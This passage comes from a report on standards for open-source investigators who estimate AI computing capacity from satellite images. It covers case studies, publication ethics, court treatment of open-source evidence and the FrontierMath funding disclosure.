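The second case, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, tested whether an analyst could identify equipment at a working site. An image from 19 October 2025 shows the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two kinds of cooling. The local utility had already published an image that labelled one substation as 8 MW and another as 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so FAS inferred that it could also supply 150 MW.

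The utility's own figures were 142 MW for the second substation and 150 MW for the third. The estimates matched these figures well, but this is a weak test because the utility had announced them in May, five months before the satellite took the image. The method also needed a labelled substation for comparison.

Epoch estimated from the cooling equipment that Colossus used between about 200 and 500 MW. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is so wide that many other figures would too.

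### Thirty-three hot turbines

Claims about the turbines at Colossus required far fewer inferences. Residents noticed the turbines in 2024, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups, describes what followed in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. SELC asked the county health department for the site's permits in August 2024 and learned that there were none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

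SELC also arranged the April flight that photographed 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor then said only 15 of them were running. SELC sent up another flight with a thermal camera, which showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025).

The thermal images were enough to refute the mayor's claim about how many turbines were operating, but they don't show how much power a turbine produces or how often it runs. SELC was preparing for a legal fight and had an interest in the answer, but anyone could count the hot spots in its pictures.

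Whether xAI had broken the law was harder to establish. FAS's account of a permit offer in 2024 doesn't fit the answer SELC received that August or xAI's application the following January. The health department said temporary turbines needed no permit, but in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that they do. That statement supports SELC's position, but in April 2025 the safest wording would have been that 35 turbines were on site, 33 were hot and the county had no permit on file.

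The images had mixed results. After SELC gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. The health department approved the other 15 in July, and in December a county board dismissed SELC's appeal as moot. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later used thermal drone footage of xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* describes an April 2026 lawsuit over 27 turbines there.

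### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS, they thought it was hard to tell from an image how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS replies that investigators can still use images to verify construction and visible equipment, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

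FAS and Epoch disagree less than they seem to. FAS concludes that images are better for checking construction than for measuring compute, and doubts that analysts could find data centres without some idea of where to look. Epoch is more optimistic, and wrote in its 2025 launch article that large chillers are hard to hide and that it could estimate capacity within "surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications.

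Epoch's results since then answer part of the objection. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these results overstate its accuracy at unfamiliar sites. Heim and Pilz were right about chip type, which investigators still usually have to get from sales data or the company. Their objection is therefore strong when an investigator has only an image, but weaker when there is also a permit and a record of the owner's purchases.

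### The 3,000 warheads

An estimate can go badly wrong when its caveats get lost, as a case from arms control shows. In 2011, a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber studied China's military tunnels and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that it had about 240.

Kristensen objected mainly that China had too little plutonium. He calculated that 3,000 warheads would need 9 to 12 tons, and that China had about 1.8 tons, enough for at most 600. The study had also misread a satellite image of a valley near Kunming as showing a base for long-range missiles, though the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for the launchers. Kristensen thought the site looked more like a munitions depot.

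The tunnels had a plausible alternative explanation. In a 2011 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, James Acton suggested that China might build 3,000 miles of tunnels to protect a small nuclear force. Zhang reached a similar conclusion in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*. Counting tunnels could not show which explanation was right, since both were consistent with a large number of them.

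The high numbers appeared to have several sources but may have had only one. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, traced them from Chinese blogs to a 1995 Hong Kong magazine, and from there to a 1986 article by an American naval officer, which looks like the original. The numbers were therefore probably an old American estimate, although they seemed to be leaked Chinese information. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) found that a list of Chinese nuclear facilities in the same material came from an anonymous internet forum post.

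Karber told the *Washington Post* that he had no idea how many weapons China had. News headlines kept words such as "may" and "up to", but Kristensen expected readers to remember the figure of 3,000. Readers can easily mistake an upper limit for the estimate itself when it is published without a lower limit or a best estimate. According to Arms Control Wonk, after critics had traced the sources, Karber changed his slides in ways that hid where the numbers came from.

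Compute investigators have an equivalent of the plutonium check. A company can't run more chips than manufacturers have made, so an investigator can compare the estimated total across the company's sites with the number of chips it could have obtained. If the total is higher, something is wrong, even if the estimate for each site looked convincing on its own.

### What an accuracy rule should require

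A rule for compute would have to be more specific than the Protocol's principle of accuracy, and would first have to specify where an estimate's range appears. Epoch publishes its general error rates on its methodology page, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's compute as 81,000 H100-equivalents with no range beside it. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that anyone may download and reuse the data, so people can easily repeat the figures without the methodology page. Putting the low and high estimates in the same row as the best one would help keep the range with the figure.

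An investigator should also give separate levels of confidence for whether a site exists and is running, how large it is, who owns the chips and who uses them. The evidence for each is different:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What could be wrong | Epoch's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists and is running | Finished buildings, turning fans, water vapour, parked cars | It could be something else, or only partly in use | Dated entries with the visual evidence |
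| Capacity | Cooling, substations, permits, company statements | Misidentified equipment or the wrong chips | Separate figures for megawatts and H100-equivalents |
| Ownership | Filings, sales data, company statements | A lease or a shell company | "Likely" where unsure, as for G42 at Stargate UAE |
| Use | Contracts and announcements | Secret rental deals | "Speculative" where unsure, as for Google DeepMind at Omaha |

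SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* notes that chips start working some time after a data centre is ready for them. Investigators who describe a data centre as "operational" should therefore specify whether they mean the building or the chips.

Investigators should then list the rival explanations for what they see. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, most of which may not be used for AI. They also mention 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Even very large power demand doesn't prove that a facility is used for AI. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a Bitcoin-mining facility in Rockdale, Texas, where the largest mine uses 700 MW.

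Epoch looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, which helps rule out warehouses and factories. At Horinger, it noted that one of three zones lacked the cooling AI would need. FAS considered whether Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

Checking an estimate against later disclosures is more convincing if the investigator publishes the estimate first and doesn't adjust the model afterwards. Epoch AI's forecasts can be tested this way. For example, *OpenAI Stargate UAE* predicts that the first two buildings will be operational on 1 December 2026, and mentions the delay at nearby Ajman. The entry's latest high-resolution image is from November 2025, so Epoch needs a newer one to check the prediction.

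When an estimate changes, readers need the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason. Epoch's Horinger entry gives much of this information for changes at the site. For instance, it records that compute rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 when another building opened, and it marks future dates as estimates. An investigator should label changes in method separately, or a reader might mistake a correction to the cooling model for the arrival of thousands of chips.

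Finally, investigators have to allow for people trying to mislead them. Companies may exaggerate, as Khazna and Musk appear to have done, so a company's statements shouldn't count as confirmation of its own claims. 404 Media quotes an Epoch entry that relied partly on Musk's posts to conclude that 110,000 chips were running. A government that had signed a treaty would be more likely to hide what it had.

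*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Several such clusters could work together on one model, and hiding them will get easier as chips become more energy-efficient. The report therefore recommends tracking chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make them, as well as watching data centres.

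Investigators who find nothing should report which areas they searched, when, and the smallest site they could have detected. Epoch does part of this by estimating the share of global compute that its data covers. But that estimate depends on its figures for chip sales, so chips made in a secret factory would be missing from both the compute Epoch has counted and the global total.

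## What should compute investigators publish, delay or withhold?

Compute investigators can usually publish the location of a large, lawful data centre and the evidence behind their estimate, but should withhold anything that would expose a worker or a source. An accusation that a government is hiding compute needs more care, because another government may act on it before anyone has checked it. In that case, investigators have good reason to release their evidence in stages, starting with people who can test it.

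Readers can't check an estimate or catch the investigators' mistakes unless they know where the site is and what the investigators saw there. But publishing the site's coordinates may help a saboteur, and linking to a photograph from inside the building may get the worker who posted it fired. A company that finds its own web page cited in a report can also take the page down.

### What trackers publish now

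FAS prints coordinates beneath its satellite images of data centres in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, China, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. They are given to a hundredth of an arcsecond, or about 30 centimetres on the ground. That is more precise than readers need to find a building the size of several football fields, but the coordinates let them find a free image of the Ajman site and look at the foundations. FAS concluded that Khazna's announcement about the steel structures was inaccurate, but it does not mention asking the company for a response.

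Epoch AI names the owner and town of the largest sites and shows their construction in annotated satellite images. Its data is free to reuse, but according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on that data, the open licence covers Epoch's measurements and not the commercial images. A reader who wants to recount the fans in a new image may have to buy it.

Other trackers sell their findings. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), SemiAnalysis and the news outlet The Information keep databases for paying subscribers and usually don't disclose their methods or sources. Epoch offers paid research and advice alongside its free data. Selling findings restricts them to buyers who can afford them, regardless of what those buyers might do with them. Clients may also be able to trade on a finding before the public hears of it.

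Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets out a policy for withholding some of the data in an older database of AI computing clusters. For clusters in China, Epoch hides names, removes source links and rounds figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000. Trusted researchers may get the full data on request.

The policy is meant to protect Epoch's public sources and make owners less likely to remove information. Epoch adopted it after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Chinese owners had already stopped reporting to the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests they wanted to reduce scrutiny and avoid American sanctions. Epoch's policy may keep useful pages online, but most readers can't check the Chinese entries.

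In November 2026, Epoch AI nevertheless published a report on a named Chinese site, Huawei's Horinger data centre. The difference is probably because the clusters database relies mainly on company disclosures and news reports, which owners can delete or stop providing, while the newer work relies heavily on satellite images, which owners can't delete or withhold. Neither FAS's report nor Epoch AI's methodology for data centres includes a comparable rule on what to withhold.

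### The Gray Spectrum

Analysts who use satellite images to study nuclear weapons have more experience with these decisions. The Stanley Center's guide *The Gray Spectrum* came out of a July 2019 workshop for such analysts, journalists and satellite companies. It cites a 1987 warning from a US congressional research office that organisations publishing satellite images could reveal military operations, provoke a foreign government into retaliating, or start a crisis by misreading the images.

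The guide borrows a ten-question framework from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. Analysts start by asking whether a decision could harm anyone and whether it involves more than law or efficiency. They gather the facts, identify everyone with a stake, and look for options beyond publishing or staying silent. Then they compare the options by asking which would:

- do the most good and the least harm
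- best respect people's rights
- treat people equally or proportionately
- serve the whole community
- reflect the kind of person they want to be

Before acting, they imagine explaining their choice to someone they respect or to a television audience. Afterwards, they review how it turned out.

One analyst's decision after the 2011 Fukushima disaster shows the value of sharing a finding privately when both publishing and withholding it carry risks. Two days after the tsunami, she obtained a satellite image showing far worse damage to the nuclear reactors than the official evacuation zone implied. Publishing it might have helped residents protect themselves, but it might also have caused panic and hindered rescuers. With four hours to decide, she sent the image privately to contacts in several governments and non-governmental organisations.

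The framework doesn't rank its five tests, so careful people can still reach opposite answers. Hanham (2022), in *Setting Your Moral Compass*, illustrates this with a case based on real events in 2017. Two students see what may be preparations for a North Korean missile launch while the American president is hinting at a pre-emptive strike. One student could argue for publishing because it treats everyone equally, and the other could argue against it because the risk of war outweighs the benefit. The real analysts did not publish, but someone else soon did. The analysts later said they would make the same decision again.

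Their experience suggests that withholding often only delays publication, but it doesn't show that they should have published first. Any analyst can argue that somebody else will publish anyway, and if everyone accepts that argument, nobody will stop to check before publishing.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a finding should be published. The Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2021), based on interviews with 20 analysts and eight journalists, found that some interviewees answered questions about ethics by describing how they ensured accuracy. A compute investigator could make the same mistake by assuming that an estimate is safe to publish because it has a proper uncertainty range.

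### Bellingcat's dilemmas

Bellingcat has often dealt with such conflicts by publishing part of an item. In 2020, it used images from an Azerbaijani Telegram channel that showed the bodies of executed Armenian soldiers. Only the position of the bodies mattered to the investigation, so Bellingcat obscured the bodies but left their position visible. An investigator with a photograph of a data centre's cooling units could similarly obscure the workers standing in front of them.

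Deciding what to publish is harder when the sensitive detail is also the evidence. Bellingcat's researchers sometimes use information about a suspect's relatives to connect the suspect to a place or another person. Readers want to see the connection, but the relatives may have done nothing wrong. Aiganysh Aidarbekova, who investigates corruption at Bellingcat, describes a choice between explaining the research and respecting the relatives' rights by publishing little. Bellingcat accepts that it may have to publish nothing.

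Methods can be sensitive too. Bellingcat has worried that a social media company might shut down a research tool after reading how investigators used it. Epoch has a similar concern about its Chinese sources. In both cases, investigators have to weigh the benefit to readers now against the possible harm to future investigations.

### Why not tell the owner first?

Computer security researchers handle sensitive findings through a well-established practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users from attackers who would exploit the flaw, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring it.

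This approach suits some compute findings. For example, an investigator might notice that a local government has posted a data centre's alarm plans with its building permit. The owner could then ask officials to remove the plans and change the alarms, and the public would lose little by waiting.

Warning the owner before publishing works badly for a secret data centre. The owner may respond by removing the servers, deleting documents and questioning staff, so the delay protects the owner instead of the public. The facts are also harder to establish than those of a software flaw, which the company can usually reproduce from the researcher's instructions. An investigator's claim about hidden chips may rest on several uncertain inferences.

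Publishing the method can also help other owners hide their sites. Intelligence analysts call a visible feature that reveals an activity a "signature". Several people interviewed for *Feeling the Burden* worried that explaining a signature would teach targets to conceal it. For example, a government trying to hide a site could copy Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

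Investigators can still use the private report and the deadline if they send the report to someone else. Under an international agreement, they would send it to the inspectors, who can enter the building and have less reason to hide what they find.

### An undeclared site

Suppose a country has agreed to declare every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. An NGO notices in free satellite images that a river beside a windowless building stays clear of ice all winter. A provincial government's tender lists transformers for the building that could power about 20 MW of computers, enough for roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. A technician has also posted a photograph of AI servers inside. The building is not on the country's public list of declared sites.

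**What is already public?** All the evidence is already public, but nobody has connected it. The government knows where its building is, and other governments can buy the same images, so publishing the location would mainly inform the public. But only a few dozen of the technician's followers may have seen the photograph. If the NGO reprinted it, the technician's employer would be able to identify and punish the technician.

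Unfortunately, the photograph is also the best evidence. A Bitcoin mine or a factory would explain the warm water and large transformers just as well. If the NGO withholds the photograph, it can show readers that a large undeclared building exists, but not that anyone violated the agreement.

Inspectors need a building's exact coordinates, but an NGO could round them to a tenth of a degree for readers, which would leave an area about 11 kilometres from north to south. If it also published a satellite image, someone could find the building within hours by matching a feature such as a bend in a river to other images of the area. The NGO therefore has to decide on the image and the coordinates together.

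**Who gets a right of reply?** The NGO should seek replies from the government, the company that operates the building and any supplier it plans to criticise. Hanham describes a research centre that had no legal duty to seek a reply but considered whether it had an ethical one. In that case, records listed a 72-year-old Cambodian man living in a one-room home as the owner of a ship suspected of carrying North Korean fuel. A researcher thought someone might have tricked him or stolen his identity. Similarly, the company named in the transformer tender might be a landlord that doesn't know what its tenant is running.

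The government might reply that it declared the site to the inspectors confidentially, so the NGO should check with them before calling the site "undeclared". It should also save the web pages and order a new satellite image before contacting anyone in the country. Its questions should specify the location and the allegation but not mention the photograph. If nobody answers, the NGO can report that, but shouldn't treat silence as a confession.

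**Should the NGO wait?** The inspectors may ask the NGO to delay publication while they negotiate access. An analyst interviewed for *Feeling the Burden* found what looked like an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear programme. Officials asked the analyst's team to wait, but the team published, and inspectors eventually got into the site. Publication didn't prevent access, but the case doesn't show that it helped. The Stanley Center changed details in some of the stories to hide people's identities, so parts of this account may have been altered.

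A fixed delay is a reasonable compromise. The NGO could wait 30 days, extend the delay once if the inspectors have a date for their visit, and publish early if new images show the operator emptying the building. It should not agree to wait indefinitely, because a government that found the accusation inconvenient could then suppress it.

**Can reviewers see what readers can't?** The NGO could ask a data-centre engineer and a specialist on the country to examine everything, including the photograph. *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (Hanham and Shin, 2020) describes a similar plan by the Open Nuclear Network, which studies nuclear risks, to review its analyses internally and have trusted outsiders challenge them before publication. Participants in the 2019 workshop also suggested that analysts form a network to review each other's work.

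The reviewers should see the photograph on the NGO's own computer and take no copies, which avoids the mistake EU DisinfoLab made when it posted raw data online. The NGO can then publish what the reviewers checked, any disagreement and, if it is safe to do so, their names. It should say only that they saw "evidence we cannot publish", since mentioning "a photograph from inside" might lead someone to search for the photographer. Readers would still have to trust reviewers the NGO chose.

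A staged release might look like this:

| Material | During the delay | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Location and satellite images | Inspectors and reviewers | Everyone, unless a government is threatening to attack |
| Transformer tender | Inspectors and reviewers | Everyone, without officials' names |
| The ice-free river | Inspectors and reviewers | Everyone, unless inspectors are using this clue to find other sites |
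| Technician's photograph | Reviewers only | Nobody else |
| Replies to the accusation | Inspectors and reviewers | Everyone |

The technician is still at some risk, because once the NGO names the site, security officers may search for posts by people who work there and find the photograph themselves. If the technician could face prison, the NGO may have to leave the public accusation to the inspectors.

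### Full openness or staged release?

Supporters of full openness can cite the danger of having to rely on officials. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in *Feeling the Burden*, recalls a time when "if the government told you something, you had to believe it", and blames that dependence for the Iraq War. Open evidence also lets strangers find errors, as they did in the estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads. Under staged release, investigators decide who learns first, and they may favour people they know or governments they like.

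Hanham's case about Dovinda, an invented country, draws on a real analyst's experience and shows how such favouritism can arise. A satellite-image consultant finds new construction at a nuclear complex in a country friendly to the West. He believes all states should face the same standard, but he fears losing his clients, most of whom are in the United States and the United Kingdom. The real analyst did not share the image but helped with a small article on the subject. Another institution then published the image, which attracted wide coverage. Investigators who want to withhold a finding should ask whether they would do the same if the site belonged to a rival country.

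Staged release lets investigators hold back details that they couldn't take back once published. In 2020, Hanham and Shin described how Hanham had studied a photograph of what North Korea presented as a nuclear warhead. She chose not to publish her measurements because they might have helped someone design a weapon. Media coverage can also lose a report's careful wording. Another analyst told the Stanley Center that their routine update on a known North Korean missile base drew so much coverage that the American and South Korean governments had to comment. Hanham suggests drafting the headline and first paragraph with particular care, because most people read nothing else.

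Full openness is the better default for sites like Ajman, where the owner has announced the project and nobody is accused of breaking an agreement. Delaying the coordinates would make FAS's work harder to check without protecting anyone. Delay is easier to justify when an investigator accuses a state of cheating, because a mistaken accusation could do serious harm within days, and the building will probably still be there if publication waits a month.

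The strongest objection is that a temporary delay can become permanent, or that the NGO might quietly change its claim after hearing what the inspectors found. The NGO can guard against both by publishing a short notice on the first day that gives the release date and a hash of its finished report, without naming the country. Readers can then check the released report against the hash. If the report contains material that must stay secret, the NGO should calculate the hash from the version it intends to publish.

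## Who holds investigators to these standards, and do the standards work?

No single body enforces standards for all open-source investigators. Courts, regulators, press councils, employers, funders and peers can each penalize bad work, but only for some investigators and some kinds of error. There is some evidence that judges give more weight to careful work. Nobody appears to have tested whether investigators who follow the Berkeley Protocol reach more accurate conclusions than those who don't. People who estimate AI compute rarely end up in court, so they answer mostly to funders and peers, some of whom have a stake in the findings.

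### Who can impose a cost?

Reporters, academics and volunteers generally don't need a licence to conduct open-source investigations. Most US states do require one for private detectives who work for paying clients, and this requirement may apply to some commercial researchers.

| Body | Whom it reaches | What it can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | People whose material becomes evidence, or whom someone sues | Discount or exclude evidence, award damages | Most findings never reach a court |
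| Data-protection regulators | Controllers | Order changes, impose fines | They look at personal data, not at whether an estimate is right |
| Press councils | Usually publishers that have joined | Publish a ruling, require a correction | Few NGOs or researchers belong |
| Employers | Staff and contractors | Retrain, discipline, dismiss | Volunteers have no employer |
| Funders | Grant holders and clients | Set conditions, withdraw money | The funder may prefer one answer |
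| Peers | Anyone who publishes a claim others can check | Refute it in public | They are unpaid, and may not bother |

Courts are the most powerful of these, but they are slow to give feedback. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), judges usually decide how much weight to give evidence only at the end of the trial. An investigator who kept poor records in the first week of an investigation may not find out until years later, or ever, because judges don't have to discuss every item in the judgment. Courts also don't penalize an NGO whose video fails to persuade the judges, because the loss falls on the side that used it.

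Regulators can punish investigators directly. Belgium's fined EU DisinfoLab and its researcher, but took more than three years to do so. The UK's main press regulator, IPSO, can make a member newspaper print a correction and can choose where it appears, but it has no such power over a think tank that never joined.

Peers can hold the widest range of investigators to these standards. Outside experts discredited the claim that China might have 3,000 warheads without needing an institution to ask them. But they could do so only because the claim was well known and they could trace its sources. An estimate that a firm sells privately to investors gets no such scrutiny.

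### Certificates and memberships

Several organisations certify individual investigators. GIAC, an American company that certifies security professionals, offers an open-source intelligence certificate to people who pass a supervised exam. The OSMOSIS Association, a membership body for investigators, offers a similar certificate and asks holders to follow a code of ethics. An exam can test whether someone knows how to trace a photograph, but not whether they will wait for confirmation before naming a suspect.

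The International Fact-Checking Network checks organisations instead. An outside assessor reads a group's published work and judges whether the group is fair, open about its sources, funding and methods, and honest about corrections. This review comes closer to checking conduct, and members must renew each year. Membership had commercial value because Meta required it of the fact-checkers it paid. No equivalent scheme covers compute research.

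*Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* (McDermott Rees and Hausknecht, 2026) found that judges and mock jurors consider expert testimony crucial, but that in court, too, it remains unclear who counts as an expert. The problem is worse when a large team did the work, because the person who testifies may not have carried out the step the defence wants to question.

### What judges have done with open-source evidence

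The best recent sign that careful methods work is a ruling by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states. On 19 November 2026, it ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) reports that this was the ICJ's first such finding against a state in its 80 years.

The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) gave both sides in the ICJ case 40 witness statements and nine analytical reports, including one on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. *ICJ*, the IIMM's own page on the case, reports that the judges gave considerable weight to the witness statements and six of the reports because of the Mechanism's "demanding methodology".

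The Mechanism is describing its own success here, and it doesn't identify which parts of its method impressed the judges. It also had witnesses, which a purely open-source team lacks. NGOs met more resistance at the hearings in January. Christopher Staker, who led Myanmar's legal team, told the judges not to assume that an NGO report proves, or even supports, a fact just because someone has cited it (Courthouse News). Under the ICJ's test, from a 2007 judgment on Bosnia, judges consider whether a source is partisan, how it produced the material, and what kind of material it is. Good documentation helps an NGO show how it produced its material, but does little if the judges consider the NGO partisan.

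The ICC's judgment against Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two militia leaders in the Central African Republic, shows the limits of documentation. The trial record included about 943 items related to Facebook. Irving and Rewald (2025) explain in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* that the judges accepted the items as authentic because Facebook had supplied the data to the Irish authorities, and dismissed claims of tampering as speculative. The judges also refused to presume that Facebook messages are unreliable just because people post falsehoods there.

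Even so, the judges held that such messages prove little unless someone who took part in the exchange, or otherwise knows about it, can explain them. An IP address was not enough to establish where a user had been. The judges trusted phone companies' call records more, because machines produce them in the ordinary course of business, but those records couldn't show who had been holding the phone. Even a perfect chain of custody would not have resolved these doubts.

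Irving and Rewald connect this reasoning to earlier case law, not to the Berkeley Protocol. The Protocol has more influence on the guidance that lawyers and judges consult. One factor in the Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* is whether someone collected an item in line with "recognised investigative standards", with the Protocol given as the example. Other factors include the credibility of the source and the preservation of the original format.

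Witness testimony still dominates ICC trials. *How is Digital Evidence Used in the International Criminal Court?* (Lecorps, Naili and colleagues, 2026) counted keywords in 756 hearing transcripts from three cases. Witness testimony came up in about 98% of the transcripts and digital evidence in about 81%, and every transcript that mentioned digital evidence also mentioned testimony. The word "witness" appeared about 81 times per transcript and "video" about 11 times. Both types of evidence were mentioned more often at trial than in pre-trial hearings, where the standard of proof is lower, but mentions of testimony increased proportionally more.

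These counts cover what people in court talked about and don't measure what persuaded the judges. The crimes took place between 2010 and 2014 in countries where fewer than 4% of people used the internet, so a trial about Ukraine might look quite different.

For *New evidence, new challenges*, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 of them then in office, about evidence that ordinary people record on their own devices. Almost all wanted to know who the source was, and one called this "the first port of call". Several preferred to use a video to support other evidence instead of relying on it alone. The judges did not see deepfakes as a major threat to such evidence, though they wanted more training.

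One judge imagined an app that receives 15,000 videos and passes 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would then want to see the other 14,000, which the prosecutor doesn't have. This is a good reason for investigators to log what they leave out. Another judge warned colleagues not to expect as much footage from Sudan as from Ukraine, because many people in Sudan have no smartphone or electricity.

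### Mock hearings and mock juries

Real judgments are rare, so lawyers and researchers have held mock hearings. *Mock Hearings*, by the human rights lawyers' group GLAN, describes one in which barristers argued over whether a court should admit open-source evidence. Joanna Korner, now an ICC judge, presided, and three members of Bellingcat gave evidence as experts. At another, in July 2025, British barristers practised cross-examining an open-source expert, including on metadata designed to record a file's origin (Starling Lab 2025). These hearings train investigators by showing them what lawyers will attack, but nobody designed them to measure whether the standards work.

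A mock trial in September 2023 was closer to an experiment, because researchers showed a recording of it to mock jurors and analysed their discussions. The prosecution relied on a real Twitter video that appeared to show a second airstrike in Yemen hitting while rescuers pulled someone from the rubble. Bellingcat had verified the video, according to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial*, but nobody could call the person who filmed it as a witness.

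Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the jurors generally thought the video was authentic because they trusted the expert, and that deepfakes were not a central concern. Many of the jurors' doubts were about relying on footage whose maker could not testify, and they spent more time on whether the evidence as a whole proved guilt. The article does not give the number of jurors.

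The jurors all watched the same trial, so the exercise can't show what difference the verification made. Researchers could test this by showing some juries a version with a full custody log and others a version without one, but they would learn only whether the log makes evidence more persuasive.

### Bias, training and supervised crowds

Whether standards improve accuracy is a separate question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

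In a 2021 experiment, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same computer evidence but different background information about the case. Examiners whose background information hinted that the suspect was innocent found the fewest traces. Examiners given identical information also often disagreed. They were professionals working on seized data, and an amateur searching social media with a theory in mind is unlikely to be less biased. The Protocol's remedy of testing several hypotheses is sensible, but the experiment didn't examine whether it reduces bias.

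Training has mixed results. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who ran the OSINT Research Studios trial, cite an experiment by Doroudi and colleagues on difficult web searches. Every kind of training worked better than none, and people who studied experts' examples improved the most. Jenkins and colleagues describe a study in which people received feedback on how well they had distinguished deepfakes from real videos. Their accuracy didn't improve, but they became more suspicious of later videos, which could lead an investigator to reject genuine evidence.

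The Studios trial is the most direct study of supervised open-source work. Students trained for half a semester and then spent five 75-minute sessions on real investigations, with a different professional leading each. One was a fact-checker who wanted to know whether a video of the American health official Anthony Fauci was genuine. The students made 196 submissions, and the professionals wrote detailed comments on 112 of them, often asking for another check. For example, one professional asked how the students knew that a scene was in Brussels.

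Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had no comparison group and did not score the answers for accuracy, so it is unknown whether the same students would have made more mistakes alone. The professionals' average rating of 2.76 out of 3 measured how useful the types of task were to their work, not how accurate the answers were.

A later project from the same university had six students use AI tools to search public data for small businesses' security weaknesses. *OSINT Clinic* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) found that the tools streamlined the work but raised privacy concerns and made progress hard to monitor. Research on such tools is also hard to check. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found no paper that released a complete, usable system. It recommends shared code, replication studies, and test plans published in advance.

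Compute estimates would be a good way to test whether standards work, because a data centre's true capacity sometimes becomes public. Researchers could collect satellite images taken before such disclosures and ask two groups of analysts to estimate each site's capacity. One group would have to write down rival explanations and have a colleague review its work, while the other would work as it liked. If the first group's errors were no smaller, these requirements would be hard to justify as a way to improve accuracy, though they might still protect people's privacy.

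### Who pays for compute research?

Satellite images and analysts' time cost money, and most of those willing to pay have a stake in the findings. An AI company may want its own sites to look impressive. An investor wants the information before other investors have it. A government may want a rival's capacity to look alarming, or its own export controls to look effective. A group campaigning against a data centre has reason to look harder for pollution than for evidence that the operator has complied with the rules. A group with a stake in the findings can still be right, as the Southern Environmental Law Center's count of xAI's turbines shows.

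Some disclosures are already good. FAS states that a GovAI fellowship funded its satellite study, and mentions the author's work for Epoch AI. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* (2020) names the donors who supported the Human Rights Center, including the Oak Foundation and Open Society Foundations. But readers can't tell from a list of donors whether any of them could see a draft, delay publication or use the data first.

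### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI learned this from a project unrelated to data centres. In November 2024, it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch released an updated version of its paper, which acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time.

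Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. After a user of the forum LessWrong raised this in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

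There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. The damage was that outsiders could not rule out a breach and contributors had lost the chance to decline.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding, access to data and intended uses. It published an account of the arrangement, including OpenAI's ownership of the problems it had commissioned. It also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, to test for an unfair advantage. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own tests and measured a score of about 10%. That score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's own figure, because OpenAI had used a more powerful setup and an earlier set of problems.

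Withholding the solutions was a stronger safeguard than disclosing the conflict of interest. Disclosure lets readers discount a result, but they have to guess by how much. With a sample that the funder can't see, they can check the result. A funder could still pay for a compute database under a similar rule, but it wouldn't see estimates before the public does, and analysts with a different funder would assess some of the sites.

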